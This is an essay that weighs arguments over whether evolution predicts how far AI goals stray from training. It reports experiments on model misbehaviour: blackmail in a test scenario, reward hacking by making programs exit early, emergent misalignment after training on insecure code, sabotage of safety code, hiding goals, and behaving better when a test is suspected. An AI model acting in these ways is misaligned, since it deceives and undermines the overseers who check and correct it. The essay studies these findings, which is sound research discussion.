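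Both sides appeal to the small size of the genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare its 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, with the 405 billion parameters of the AI model Llama 3.1. At two bytes each, those parameters take up about a thousand times as much space. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that because the genome is so small, selection could shape motives only coarsely, while gradient descent ties a network's behaviour closely to its data. They add, as Pope does, that human learning is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

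Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson. They argue that human ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and because natural selection had so few genes to work with, the easiest way to make people seem like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent can produce an enormous number of patterns of friendly conversation, so it can make an AI seem like a good friend without making it one. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they add that people probably came to wince at others' pain because they use their own brains to model similar brains. A network that starts out unlike a human brain can't use itself to model people in this way.

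Both sides are partly right, because finer control should make a system's behaviour fit its training more closely but leaves open which of many possible goals produces that behaviour. But if human kindness depended on a bottleneck that AI training lacks, so did the human taste for ice cream. The more Yudkowsky and Soares stress the differences between evolution and AI training, the less they can use the human case to show how far AI goals will stray.

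Sotala contrasts the many motives that evolution produced with a single constant reward, but this contrast has weakened as developers have changed how they train models. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* describes how recent models first learn to predict text, then train on solving mathematical problems, on answers that another model rates highly, and on various other goals. This mix of goals is closer to the mix of motives that selection produced.

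How much these differences need to help depends on what people ask AI to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers need a system that follows instructions safely, which it can do even with somewhat alien motives. They don't need one whose long-term aims would be safe to pursue without limit, according to the paper. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes likewise traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much freedom a system has and how closely people supervise it, though he ends up mostly pessimistic.

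### Can evidence count against the argument?

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticize the book for relying on parables instead of data. They argue that millions of people use AI models every day in situations not covered in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained repeatedly to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever it wanted. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made biscuits plans to poison the office. They say that sharing food is consistent with such a plan, but that nobody should believe the plan exists without specific evidence.

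The comparison with a colleague is incomplete, because people trust colleagues partly from long experience of human beings, whose brains and upbringings are much alike. They have only a few years' experience of AI models, which developers train to behave in a friendly way. This justifies uncertainty about the models' motives, but not near-certainty that those motives are bad.

The essay also discusses the supplement's list of real misbehaviour, which includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a period in which Grok praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues call the behaviours distinctly human, and rare. They seem right that the behaviours are human, though a human motive doesn't make blackmail much less worrying. How rare they are depends on the situation. In a scenario that Aengus Lynch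 and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2025 to tempt models into blackmail, Claude Opus 4 attempted it 96 per cent of the time.

The supplement's answer to the "human drives" theory is that predicting a person is different from being one. A model can learn what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and what friends say without becoming a friend. By the same reasoning, the bad behaviour on the list could be imitation of human villains, in which case it would not be evidence of alien drives.

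Soares had already responded to the charge of unfalsifiability in 2022. He said in advance that he wouldn't count a model's skill at answering moral questions as good news, because a system can improve at this without its deeper motives changing. He named things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that passed important thresholds of ability without a left turn. But he couldn't specify those thresholds, and he admitted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. So the theory is falsifiable in principle, but it rules out very little that anyone could observe beforehand. A commenter on Barnett's essay defends this, arguing that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and that a logical argument can still be sound before then.

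*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that a comparison with evolution was reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now train models and watch what they do in new situations. The paper likens this to estimating the toll of a war. The fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a sensible starting point for guessing the toll of the next one, but it would be absurd to rely on that fact for a war already under way and ignore the reports from the front.

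One commenter replies that evolution was only evidence for an abstract argument that good performance in training doesn't show how a system achieves it. That argument doesn't depend on the analogy. Experiments on today's models are also an indirect guide to far more capable ones, but they are a much closer guide than evolution. Where the two conflict about trained networks, the experiments should take precedence.

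### What trained models do outside training

The first clear cases came from games. In 2021 and 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a maze, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after the cheese had moved. These are real examples of the red-door thought experiment. A commenter on Sotala's essay instead sees the agents as consistent, because each kept doing what had earned it rewards, and both descriptions fit. The designers also had a remedy that evolution lacked. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

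Language models can learn broader dispositions than the specific behaviour they are trained on. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. When they then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions. The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

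That comparison is hard to fit to the evolutionary story. The model wrote the same faulty code in both versions, so a process that shaped it only through its outputs should have had much the same result. The versions differed in what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of character deceives a user, and became more like that character in general. Natural selection had no equivalent of this, since our ancestors didn't start with a range of human characters already learned.

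Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar effect in training closer to what companies do. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the test counts as passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in half of its answers.

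Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving in more independent tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of this pattern, in which training corrects behaviour in the situations trainers check but not elsewhere. But telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated. Because the researchers made sure the model knew about the cheats, the experiment shows that careless rewards can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't measure how often they do.

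Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) taught two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour, such as lying about their work or secretly underperforming. In tests across more than 180 settings unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. Drops this large are evidence against the view that good behaviour normally collapses outside training.

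A few serious failures remained, and the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. The researchers found that this reasoning about tests itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model detects no sign of a test, a problem that did not arise in studies of gull chicks or foragers.
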